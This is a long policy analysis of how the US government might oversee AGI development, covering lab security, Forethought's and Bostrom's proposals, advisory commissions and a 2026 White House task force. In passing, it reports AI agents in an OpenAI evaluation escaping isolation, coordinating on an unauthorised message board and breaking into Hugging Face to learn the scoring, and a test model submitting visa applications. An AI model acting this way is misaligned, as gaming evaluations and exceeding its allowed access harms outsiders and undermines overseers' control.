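Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, make the fullest case that private companies cannot protect AGI development. After spending a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and researchers at AI companies, they concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states regularly stole model weights, the files that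 make up a trained model. One researcher described a running joke that their own company was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on all of it.

A former OpenAI researcher attributed poor security at AI companies to incentives, but called this a guess. On this account, a company that slowed down to improve its security would fall behind its competitors, while one with poor security could expect mild punishment at worst. If the guess is right, better management inside one company will not solve the problem, but a rule that binds every company might, because no company would fall behind by obeying it.

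Outsiders cannot check much of this evidence because many of the witnesses are anonymous. "Penetrated" is also vague and could mean one informant on the staff or a complete copy of the best model. Public cases, such as that of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms, confirm that theft happens but not that every lab is compromised.

Putting the government in charge would leave some of the weaknesses in place. Harris and Harris warn that a national project relying on today's supply chains could install compromised Chinese components in its data centres. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and moving these supply chains to the United States would take years. Harris and Harris therefore recommend several measures the government could begin without a national project.

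The defence industry offers a model for controlling AI companies without buying them. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) points out that private companies such as Lockheed Martin build most of America's advanced weapons under tight government control. Their staff need security clearances, the law limits what they may share with foreigners, and officials work inside their plants to check quality and compliance. Congress could impose similar conditions on AI companies. Requiring clearances would be painful, because many researchers at the leading labs are Chinese nationals who might not get one, but a federal laboratory would face the same difficulty.

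### The pace of the work

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were among about 1,200 that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, the main purpose was to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

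No foreign spy was involved, so better protection against theft would not have prevented the incident. Government ownership would not have prevented it either, unless federal staff had contained the agents better than OpenAI did. The incident does show that a company's internal testing can harm outsiders who never agreed to the risk, which is a common reason for governments to regulate an industry.

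On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on pace, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Altman promised to match it. Coordinating on pace requires companies to act together, however, and competitors that agreed among themselves to slow down might violate antitrust law.

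Trump rejected the idea two days later. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. Suspicion of the companies' motives is reasonable, since a general slowdown would help the current leaders keep their lead. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened regardless of their motives, and a rule can be sound even if it also benefits the firms it covers.

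These events changed what supporters of government direction could plausibly ask for. In 2024, the commission wanted to help companies move faster by giving them long contracts and first claim on supplies. By September 2026, the heads of the leading companies were saying they were moving too fast, and more contracts would make that problem worse. OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks in August, but a company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up. The companies lacked an authority that could make all of them slow down together.

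A federal programme would not necessarily slow AGI development. Its pace would depend on the people in charge, and in 2026 the president who would have appointed them opposed slowing down. A government less cautious than the companies would hold the same powers as the more cautious one that supporters of central direction sometimes imagine.

### One project or many companies

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the possible benefits of a single project in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Developers with no close competitor could stop at a dangerous moment, and Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable. They could also delay the most dangerous military uses and protect model weights more easily. A project confined to the United States would bring only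 some of these benefits because, as Hastings-Woodhouse grants, it would still have foreign competitors.

The first drawback Forethought lists is that a centralised project makes it easier for a few people to control the technology and abuse it. Centralisation may also reduce innovation. Bostrom cites the secrecy of the Manhattan Project as a reason for concern. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president. AGI could make such secrecy more dangerous. Someone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers, police officers and analysts, who can refuse. AI systems that did their work would remove that check.

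A single project would also have a single set of leaders, and nobody else would be in a position to correct their mistakes. If they chose the wrong technical approach, the country would have no alternative under way. The effect on security is mixed. One project is easier to guard than five companies, because a thief who wants a frontier model needs to steal only from the least careful of the five. But a thief who got into the single project could take everything, and a saboteur would know where to attack.

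Forethought tentatively favours an international project as a way to limit the danger of one government controlling AGI. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win routine decisions. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need a two-thirds majority and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, who would include Britain, Japan and Germany. The leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres. Forethought presents the proposal as unfinished and admits that the project could be slow and bureaucratic. It also wants training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to build a lead that leaves room to pause, though a country outside the project might see only the lead and not the intention to pause.

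Bostrom, a philosopher who was writing about superintelligence before the current AI boom, would keep AGI development in private companies. In his "open global investment" model, people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies, and could block a product or halt the development of more advanced models until they met safety standards. It would also promise not to nationalise the companies. This would split power between the companies and the state, and give foreign investors a reason to want an American company to succeed.

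Bostrom argues that his model would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership. He compares the two by the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates that global share ownership has a coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have a coefficient of about 0.96. Ownership would be less unequal under Bostrom's model, but it would be extremely unequal under both, and poor countries would have little say.

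His model has two larger problems. The first is that a later Congress could break the promise not to nationalise. Bostrom suggests making this harder by placing data centres abroad and by letting groups of foreign countries jointly switch off American ones. An American government worried about sabotage seems very unlikely to agree to this. The second problem, which Bostrom accepts, is that ordinary regulation would lag behind AI that improved very quickly, and officials might then have to work inside the company or run it in partnership with the owners. In that scenario, which is the one that most worries supporters of central direction, his alternative would start to resemble what they propose.

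Bostrom shows that a country could have a single AGI developer without a government project. The state could license one company and bar all others from developing AGI, and the licensed company could keep its private shareholders. He takes no position on whether one developer would be better than several. If the main benefit of central direction is that the developer can pause without being overtaken by a domestic rival, an exclusive licence could provide it too.

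### What each premise can support

If AGI would bring a lasting advantage and China is racing for it, the government could respond with one federal project, subsidies for several companies, or better protection for the models that American companies already have. The two premises make all three responses more urgent, but they are no reason to prefer the federal project, which is also the most likely to provoke sabotage.

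Poor security at the companies is a reason for compulsory standards, inspections and clearances. It is hard for one company to slow down by itself, which is a reason for an authority that can order every company to stop. Both problems call for the power to permit or forbid, which a regulator can hold without building anything.

Only the premise that a government-directed effort would do better supports giving a commission the further power to fund and run the work. That premise is most plausible where regulation would fail, either because inspectors could not tell what a company was training or because systems improved so quickly that someone had to make new safety decisions every day. Nobody has shown that either condition holds for frontier AI, and the United States has barely tried binding rules that would help it find out.

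## Commissions that advise

An advisory commission's recommendations are not binding, but Congress has used such commissions to prepare laws on several new technologies. It set up commissions on AI and cybersecurity in 2018 and one on biotechnology in 2021, all tied to national security. Members of both parties have since proposed more, including some to work out how the government should oversee AI.

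### How advice becomes law

Congress usually creates a commission in a short section of a much larger bill. Party leaders and the heads of the relevant committees choose most of the members, so the politicians who will receive the report trust some of the people who write it. The staff then prepare the recommendations both as argument and as draft legislative text that a committee can copy into a bill. A member of Congress offers that text as an amendment. If the House and Senate agree on it, it goes to the president with the rest of the bill.

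Few bills get that far on their own, so commissions try to attach their proposals to one that Congress is bound to pass. They favour the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy each year. The act for fiscal year 2022 was the 61st in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act*, and members who dislike one provision seldom vote against the whole. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the act for fiscal year 2021, and Congress overrode him, the only override of his first term. That act created the Office of the National Cyber Director, which the cybersecurity commission had proposed in March 2020. It seems very unlikely that a separate bill for a new White House office would have won two-thirds of both chambers.

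This route suits advice about what the Pentagon should buy or how it should organise itself. Rules on which AI models private companies may train fall mostly under other committees, whose leaders can object to including them in a defence bill. The act also only authorises spending, and the money itself comes through separate appropriations bills.

### The AI commission of 2018 to 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in section 1051 of the defence act for 2019. It told the commission to consider how to advance AI to meet the country's security and defence needs, so the commission's job was to promote the technology more than to restrain it. The act also gave it five definitions of AI to work from. Congress appointed 12 of the 15 members, the defence secretary two and the commerce secretary one, HSToday reported. Eric Schmidt, the former Google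 chief executive, was chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chairman.

The commission started with $10 million, which the Pentagon transferred from its own 2019 appropriations, according to a memo released by the Department of Defense (2020). In January 2019, weeks before the commission's first report was due, C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) questioned whether the money and time would suffice. The time proved too short, and Congress extended the commission by a year. The commission delivered its 756-page final report in March 2021, more than two and a half years after the law that created it.

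The commission wanted $32 billion for AI research outside defence, and a National AI Research Resource to give researchers and students access to data and computing power. A table that Federal Budget IQ (2021) took from the appendix to the commission's report lists sums of up to $50 billion for a new National Technology Foundation, and $40 million for an academy to train digital staff for the government.

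It is hard to establish how much of this Congress enacted. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), which relied on an article in Wired, claimed that the commission's recommendations had entered more than 190 laws in 2021 alone. That cannot be right, because Congress numbers its laws in order and the defence act it passed that December was only the 81st since January. The figure may refer to individual provisions or recommendations.

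Smaller counts are more believable but cover only part of the record. House Armed Services Committee members Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik put nearly a dozen of the commission's recommendations into the committee's version of the 2022 defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA*. With Honor, an advocacy group that lobbied for some of the commission's priorities, counted seven of them in the final act. The act also required the defence secretary to report whether the Pentagon intended to carry out each recommendation that concerned it, according to a Stanford HAI summary. The Pentagon had to respond to these recommendations but could reject them.

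Congress did less on the expensive recommendations. In *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari* (2023), the commission's former executive director told senators that Congress had passed "many" of the commission's legislative recommendations. But he also asked them to appropriate the $32 billion and to establish and fund the research resource, both of which the commission had recommended two years earlier.

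### Investors and closed doors

Some of the commission's members stood to profit from the government spending on AI that they advised on. They included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle. While he chaired the commission, Schmidt remained a technical adviser to Google's parent company until 2020. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he headed the list of investors in Rebellion Defense, an AI start-up founded in 2019 and valued at $1 billion. For most of his time on the commission, he also led the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board.

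In the commission's defence, few people outside the industry had built large AI systems, and Congress chose most of the members knowing where they worked. The members also counted as federal employees, who may not take part in official matters that affect their own finances. But that rule generally applies to specific matters such as a contract, not to broad policy advice. A commissioner who owned shares in AI companies could therefore recommend that the government spend billions more on AI without necessarily breaking the rule.

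When the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt paid for much of its staff to continue at the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank that later asked for several national AGI programmes. The think tank's spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that lawyers would closely monitor potential conflicts of interest there, but this assurance did not cover the commission's finished work.

The commission met in private for much of its life. In September 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, asked for its records and for advance notice of its meetings. The commission acknowledged the request but did nothing more, and EPIC sued two weeks later. The government first argued that the commission was not an agency and so was not subject to the Freedom of Information Act. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this argument in December 2019. The government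 then argued that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee, which the law requires to meet in public.

McFadden also rejected that argument in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020). He compared the commission to Janus, the Roman god with two faces, and held that it had to obey both laws. But he dismissed some of EPIC's claims because the commission lacked "substantial independent authority". To decide whether a body has that authority, courts consider whether it can investigate and whether it can make final, binding decisions.

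The commission held its first public plenary on 20 July 2020, about seven months before its final report (EPIC 2020). When EPIC settled its lawsuit against the commission, it complained that the commission had done much of its work in secret before that meeting (EPIC 2021). Congress had placed the commission in the executive branch. A new AI commission might not face a similar lawsuit if Congress put it in the legislative branch, as it did with the later biotechnology commission, because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover that branch.

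### Commissions with legislators on them

Four of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's 14 commissioners were serving members of Congress, so they could help write a recommendation, introduce it as a bill and vote for it. One of them, Langevin, later sponsored the AI commission's amendments.

Congress also required the commission to review the implementation of its recommendations each year. The commission closed as a government body in late 2021, but a non-profit successor has continued the reviews. The latest, *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025), grades the 82 recommendations from March 2020. The figures are percentages.

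| Status | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 22.0 | 30.5 | 40.2 | 47.6 | 35.4 |
| Nearing implementation | 13.4 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 31.7 | 34.1 |
| On track | 43.9 | 26.8 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 17.1 |
| Progress limited | 15.9 | 12.2 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 11.0 |
| Significant barriers | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

A recommendation counts as implemented once Congress has passed a law, the president has issued an order or someone has taken other definitive action. This standard is generous because it does not measure whether the action made anyone safer. The successor organisation also campaigns for the recommendations it grades, so it had little to gain by finding that the number implemented fell from 39 to 29 in 2025. That makes the finding more persuasive.

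Ma attributes the reversal to cuts in staff and funding and to changes in leadership and priorities. The director of national intelligence closed a cyber intelligence centre that the Biden administration had re-established. The White House proposed to cut the budget of the government's cybersecurity agency by nearly 17% and its workforce by about a third. The national cyber director's office survived, but the national cyber director can review other agencies' cyber budgets, not change them.

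The 12 members of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) also include two sitting senators and two sitting representatives, split evenly between the parties. The commission warned in its final report of April 2025 that the United States had three years to avoid falling behind China. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) counts 49 recommendations in the report, including a biotechnology office in the White House and at least $15 billion of federal investment over five years.

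The commission has stayed open to push for its recommendations. By its own count, its ideas appeared in 21 provisions signed into law by January 2026 (NSCEB, *Year in Review & Year Ahead*, 2026). By August the total was 26 provisions, reflecting 25 recommendations "either in full or in part" (NSCEB, 2026). Because partial adoption counts, a law that told the Pentagon to write a strategy could be included alongside one that created a new office.

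The legislators on the commission have also introduced its proposals as bills. In September 2026 its chairman, Senator Todd Young, and two other commissioners, Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna, were among the sponsors of two bills to protect biological data and laboratories from attack. According to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the commission announced the bills.

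The money has been much harder to get. In *SASC Recognizes Importance of Biotechnology in Shaping Conventional Warfare* (2025), NSCEB welcomed a Senate committee's defence bill that added $25 million for research and manufacturing and $157 million for a naval laboratory. Even if Congress had provided all $182 million, it would have been about 6% of one year's share of the $15 billion.

In June 2026 the same committee approved a provision closer to AI regulation. It would require the defence secretary to write a framework for judging whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons or cause other biological harm, according to NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026). The Pentagon could not buy a model inconsistent with the framework, but companies that did not sell to the Pentagon would not have to follow it.

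Congress set the biotechnology commission to end on 31 December 2026, but the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has existed since 2000 and reports every year. The Senate majority and minority leaders, the speaker of the House and the House minority leader each choose three of its 12 members, so each party fills half the seats. Members serve two-year terms and are mostly former officials and policy specialists, not sitting legislators.

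A permanent commission can repeat a recommendation until Congress is ready for it. But the commissioners who called for a national AGI programme in 2024 could not introduce a bill to create one, and their proposal contained little that a sympathetic legislator could use to draft it.

### Bills for new AI commissions

In June 2023 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, introduced the *National AI Commission Act* (2023) with Ken Buck, a Republican, and Anna Eshoo, a Democrat. It would have created a commission to work out how the government should regulate AI, with 20 members split evenly between Democratic and Republican appointments. The four party leaders in Congress would have chosen three members each, and the president would have chosen the other eight, four of them from lists supplied by the opposing party's leaders. No single group, whether industry, computer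 science, civil society or government, could have held a majority.

The commission would have written three reports in about two years: an interim report six months after its members were appointed, a final report six months later and a follow-up after another year. The bill required the final report to recommend a comprehensive, binding regulatory framework, and the commission to consider whether a new body could oversee powerful general-purpose AI. The commission would have had no power to compel testimony. If someone refused to provide documents, it could only have notified congressional committees and investigators.

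The bill went to the House science committee and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Its sponsors never publicly blamed its failure on any one objection, and the trade group for large technology companies had praised it. But it was a standalone bill rather than part of the defence act, and it lost a sponsor when Buck left Congress in March 2024. Lieu has since turned to stronger measures, including the AI Kill Switch Act.

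Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced a narrower proposal in early 2026. Their Economy of the Future Commission Act would create a commission to study how AI affects jobs, training and taxes. Bajraktari had asked for a commission on this subject in 2023. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* reports that ten members of Congress would form the core of the commission and choose its other members. The majority leaders in the two chambers would appoint six of the ten, and the minority leaders would appoint four. After November's elections, this means a commission created in 2027 would start with a Democratic majority. MeriTalk notes that each party would have to have one co-chair.

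The commission would report on expected changes in employment within seven months and recommend laws within 13. Google and IBM support the bill, and a Microsoft executive praised it. The companies have little reason to object, since retraining workers would not restrict what they build. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it before 3 January 2027.

In December 2025 the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy without waiting for a law, with Lieu as one of its co-chairs. Republicans have no seats on it. While Democrats were in the minority, it could do little more than hear from experts and prepare positions. From January 2027 its members will belong to the House majority and can take proposals directly to their committees. A one-party report may be quicker to write, but it gives Republican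 senators no stake in the result, and Democrats would need some of their votes to override a veto.

### Which recommendations Congress accepts

Including serving legislators on a commission seems to help, but does not guarantee success. The Future of Defense Task Force, a group of House members, also had direct access to the defence bill. About a year and a half after it reported, the Office of Rep. Moulton (2023) counted 14 of its 55 recommendations, or 25%, as fully or nearly implemented. The Solarium commission had reached about 35% after a similar time, counting recommendations "nearing implementation". The two groups graded themselves by different standards, so the gap may mean little.

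The content of a recommendation appears to matter more. Congress readily accepts new offices, strategies and reports inside the Pentagon, which cost little and take nothing away from its own members. It has resisted the Solarium commission's request for a single cybersecurity committee in each chamber, which would have required existing committees to give up some of their power. It has also been slow to provide the tens of billions of dollars that the AI and biotechnology commissions requested.

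A federal body that directed AGI development would need a large budget and would take power from existing committees and agencies. It would also impose limits on companies, which these commissions seldom proposed. Their record is therefore a poor guide to whether Congress would accept a recommendation to create such a body. Congress also tends to set up commissions on subjects where it already wants to act, so some of the laws that commissions claim as successes might have passed without them.

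### Whether a two-year study is too slow

If Congress had passed Lieu's bill on the day he introduced it and everyone had met the deadlines, the commission's final report would have appeared in August 2024. A month later, OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that gives better answers when it uses more computing power on a question. If the commission had defined dangerous systems only by the computing power used to train them, its definition would have started to look dated almost at once. The commission could have corrected this in its follow-up report in August 2025, but it would then have closed, about ten months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

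The AI commission's advice aged better than this example might suggest. The commission reported 20 months before the release of ChatGPT, which transformed the field, yet a year after that release Bajraktari could still make the same case for research money and shared computing power. Congress had taken longer to act on those proposals than the six months an earlier report would have saved.

A commission can also release its advice in stages. The biotechnology commission sent Congress a set of proposals in May 2024, and by December lawmakers had put several into the defence act, according to NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024). The commission's final report came four months later. Seven months from proposal to law is quick for Congress, and a proposal that misses one year's defence act may have to wait for the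 next. This timetable could work for deciding which agency should oversee AI and what powers it should have, but it would be too slow for deciding whether a company may start a training run next week. That decision would require officials who already had the authority to refuse.

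## Task forces that coordinate the executive branch

A president can act without waiting for Congress by bringing together officials who already have legal powers. Trump did this in October 2026 by creating the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal work on AI. It held its first official meeting 11 days after he announced it.

### How coordination works

A coordinating task force has no legal powers of its own and relies on those of its members. Suppose foreign hackers copy an AI company's best model. The FBI can investigate, the Treasury can impose sanctions on the thieves, and the Pentagon can reconsider what it lets the company handle. On its own, each might act without telling the others. A task force can get them to agree on who acts first, and it can take any disagreement to the president. Much of its influence comes from being able to go to the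 president, because agencies have more reason to cooperate with a chair the president listens to.

A task force created without a statute has no money of its own. Agencies lend it staff and pay for its work from their existing budgets, so a department that dislikes the plan can choose to contribute very little.

The White House has coordinated AI policy this way before. In 2018 the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body, chartered a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to "advise and assist" it on federal AI research. Congress later wrote a coordinating office and an interagency committee into law (U.S. Code, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, 2024), and a president cannot repeal those provisions by order.

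### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Force in a social media post on 4 October. He gave it the job of ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protecting the interests of Americans, the Associated Press reported. He also said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

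The name follows Executive Order 14434, the renaming order Trump had signed five days earlier. Agencies do not have to reissue old regulations or contracts to match, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*. Trump's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a statutory definition and advise whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. The Pentagon has since renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office got a new logo and web address, while its programmes and contracts continued unchanged.

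Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in August 2026, chairs the Force. During Trump's first term, he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Accounts of the other members differ. The Associated Press named Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, added Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A Hungarian report, Infostart's *Donald Trump megint lépett egy váratlant MI-ügyben* (2026), also listed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. If that is right, Wiles belongs to a group that reports to her and Trump. The shorter lists may name only the leaders.

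According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter also names two "external participants": David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was previously Trump's AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Their title may matter legally. Federal law generally requires advisory committees with outside members to meet in public, the rule EPIC used against the AI commission, but it exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials. In a 2005 case about an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, a federal appeals court held that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto. If Sacks and Rice have neither, they can advise the Force without opening its meetings to the public.

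Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October. The Force then divided up the work, which Clayton and the White House described in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

| Person | Main position | Work for the Force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chairs the Force; leads work on the White House Accord with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross |
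| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering | Incident reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Law enforcement and responsibility |
| David Sacks | Outside participant | Study of AI risks |

Some of these officials are better suited to their assignments than others. Ferguson's agency can investigate companies and sue them. Kupor's agency manages the federal workforce and has no authority over power stations or water systems, so his committee will depend on departments that have it.

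The charter gives the Force 120 days to report to Trump. The 120 days began when members adopted the charter, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, so the report is due on 12 February 2027. The White House's account of the meeting described the Force itself as established for 120 days. Read literally, this means the Force will expire on the day its report is due unless Trump extends it.

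The report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The Force is also commissioning a separate risk study from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other civilian technology with military uses; and "model control and accountability". The third subject is the closest the Force comes to examining whether companies can control AGI.

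### The White House Accord

The Force also took over an earlier voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The companies that signed promised to monitor safety internally, accept independent outside reviews and give a board committee responsibility for compliance. The accord has no legal force of its own, though Trump called it "morally binding", as Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* reported.

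Existing law might still give the accord some legal force. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has done so with firms that broke their published privacy promises. It could try the same argument against an AI company that advertised that it followed the accord and then didn't. The FTC would have to show that the broken promise mattered to consumers, which would be easier for a paid chatbot than for an experiment inside a laboratory.

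The Force's most concrete result by early December was a year-end deadline for the signatories to hire outside auditors. The accord already included a promise of outside review. Setting a deadline is useful work for a coordinating body, but a company that misses this one faces no set penalty.

### Reporting incidents

In October the Force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". Stan reported that the Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael's committee is to design a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards).

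The warning was not backed by equally strong powers. Participants in the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg. The charter proposes examining whether the law should require companies to report such incidents. But Yeni Şafak reported that Clayton's office has emphasised voluntary standards over mandatory restrictions.

Voluntary reporting works only if companies believe that honesty will not hurt them too much. They would report to a group whose leaders include the chairman of the FTC and a senior official at the Pentagon, which buys their products. Anthropic has particular reason to be careful, because the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk earlier in 2026. In the 1970s, pilots were similarly reluctant to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could punish them. Since 1976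 they have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The Force could copy this arrangement without a new law by choosing an agency with no enforcement role to receive the reports.

### The Justice Department's task force

Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing involving AI. The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo dated 13 October and announced it on 5 November. MeriTalk reported that two senior officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, lead the task force and that its members come from the FBI and the department's antitrust, civil, criminal and national security divisions, among others.

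The task force is also mainly a coordinating body. Its jobs include organising criminal and civil cases involving AI, keeping offices from interfering with each other, recommending priorities and dealing with Clayton's Force. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle a case. National Law Review says this does not appear to require separate approval, but could slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case.

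Unlike the Force, the department can issue subpoenas and prosecute people. But the criminal laws it would use are better suited to prosecuting hackers than developers who lose control of a model. Trump's June 2026 order on AI told the attorney general to prioritise existing laws against people who use AI to break into computers. The main federal hacking law generally requires proof that someone gained access intentionally. To prove a hacking charge after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, prosecutors would have had to show that someone at OpenAI intended the break-in. If nobody did, the charge would be difficult to prove, though the company might face civil claims.

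The new task force also takes over the work of one that the department set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. It could therefore remove some rules that bind AI companies and enforce others. Its memo calls for proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

### The National Space Council

The White House has a much longer record of coordinating space policy. Congress created the National Aeronautics and Space Council in 1958. President Kennedy made his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, its chairman, and in 1961 asked him to find a space project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union. Johnson's answer helped lead to the Moon landings. President Nixon abolished the council in 1973.

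Congress provided for a successor, the National Space Council, in 1988, and President George H. W. Bush set it up the next year under Vice President Dan Quayle. Its staff developed plans for a return to the Moon and a mission to Mars, but clashed with NASA over how to carry them out. The council could not give NASA orders, so only Bush could replace the agency's administrator, which he did in 1992. Congress still refused to pay for the Mars programme.

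President Clinton left the council without staff from 1993. Trump revived it in 2017, noting in his order that it had never been formally abolished. Congress had written the council into law, but that did not keep it working under a president who did not want to use it. The Force has less protection because no statute provides for it and its charter is short.

However, a change of party does not have to end such a body. President Biden kept the council in 2021 and put Vice President Kamala Harris in charge. A future president might also keep the Force if its committees had become a convenient way to manage AI.

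The revived council moved quickly while a president took an interest. In June 2018 Trump acted on its advice and told the Commerce Department to take over the military's job of warning civilian satellite operators about possible collisions. For 2020 the administration asked Congress for $10 million for the Commerce office responsible. Congress provided $2.3 million and ordered a study of whether Commerce was the right department for the job. The council had settled the policy in about a year, but the new warning service did not begin until September 2024, largely because Congress controlled the money.

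### What the Force can and cannot do

The Force can advise Trump and coordinate agencies, which are the two weakest of the four powers a federal body can hold over a technology. It cannot license a model or stop a training run. It also does not fund or build AI, unlike the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to use AI in science.

The Force might still persuade an agency to forbid something. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline, the strongest federal action against an AI model in 2026, and the Force could recommend a similar step. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is not on any published list of the Force's members. If he is not a member, the Force would have to ask for his help or go through Trump.

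The first argument for the Force is its speed. Congress would have needed months to create a commission and longer to appoint its members. Clayton also oversees 18 intelligence organisations, so he can compare what a company reports about a theft with what American spies know about the thief. He can do this, and bring an enforcement agency and the Pentagon into the same discussion, without new legislation. These advantages matter in an emergency that existing law already covers, such as a foreign attack on an AI company.

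They matter less when the danger comes from the company's own model and the company is breaking no law. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) also describes the cabinet as "fiercely divided" on AI, and a group drawn largely from the administration may settle for whatever its factions can accept. Sacks and Rice bring outside voices, but both have served in Republican administrations, and the published lists include no independent safety researcher. Clayton has told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). He may be right, but that view gives him, as chair, a reason to hesitate before recommending that anyone slow down.

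Democrats have focused on the Force's lack of legal authority. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the Force had no durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so the Force will deliver its report just as they can begin advancing their own bills.

Clayton expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Both agencies talk constantly with the firms they oversee, but they also have statutory powers, and Congress has given the Force nothing comparable. The SEC can take a firm to court, and the Federal Reserve can send examiners into a bank and restrict its business if they find serious problems.

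## Crash programmes run by a single executive

A crash programme is a government effort with one stated goal, a deadline, one responsible executive and priority access to money and materials. It can hire engineers and pay for a factory. The Super Intelligence Force can do neither, though it can settle a dispute between agencies. The best-known American crash programmes are the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and Operation Warp Speed. All three produced what the government had asked for, and people who want a national AGI programme often cite them.

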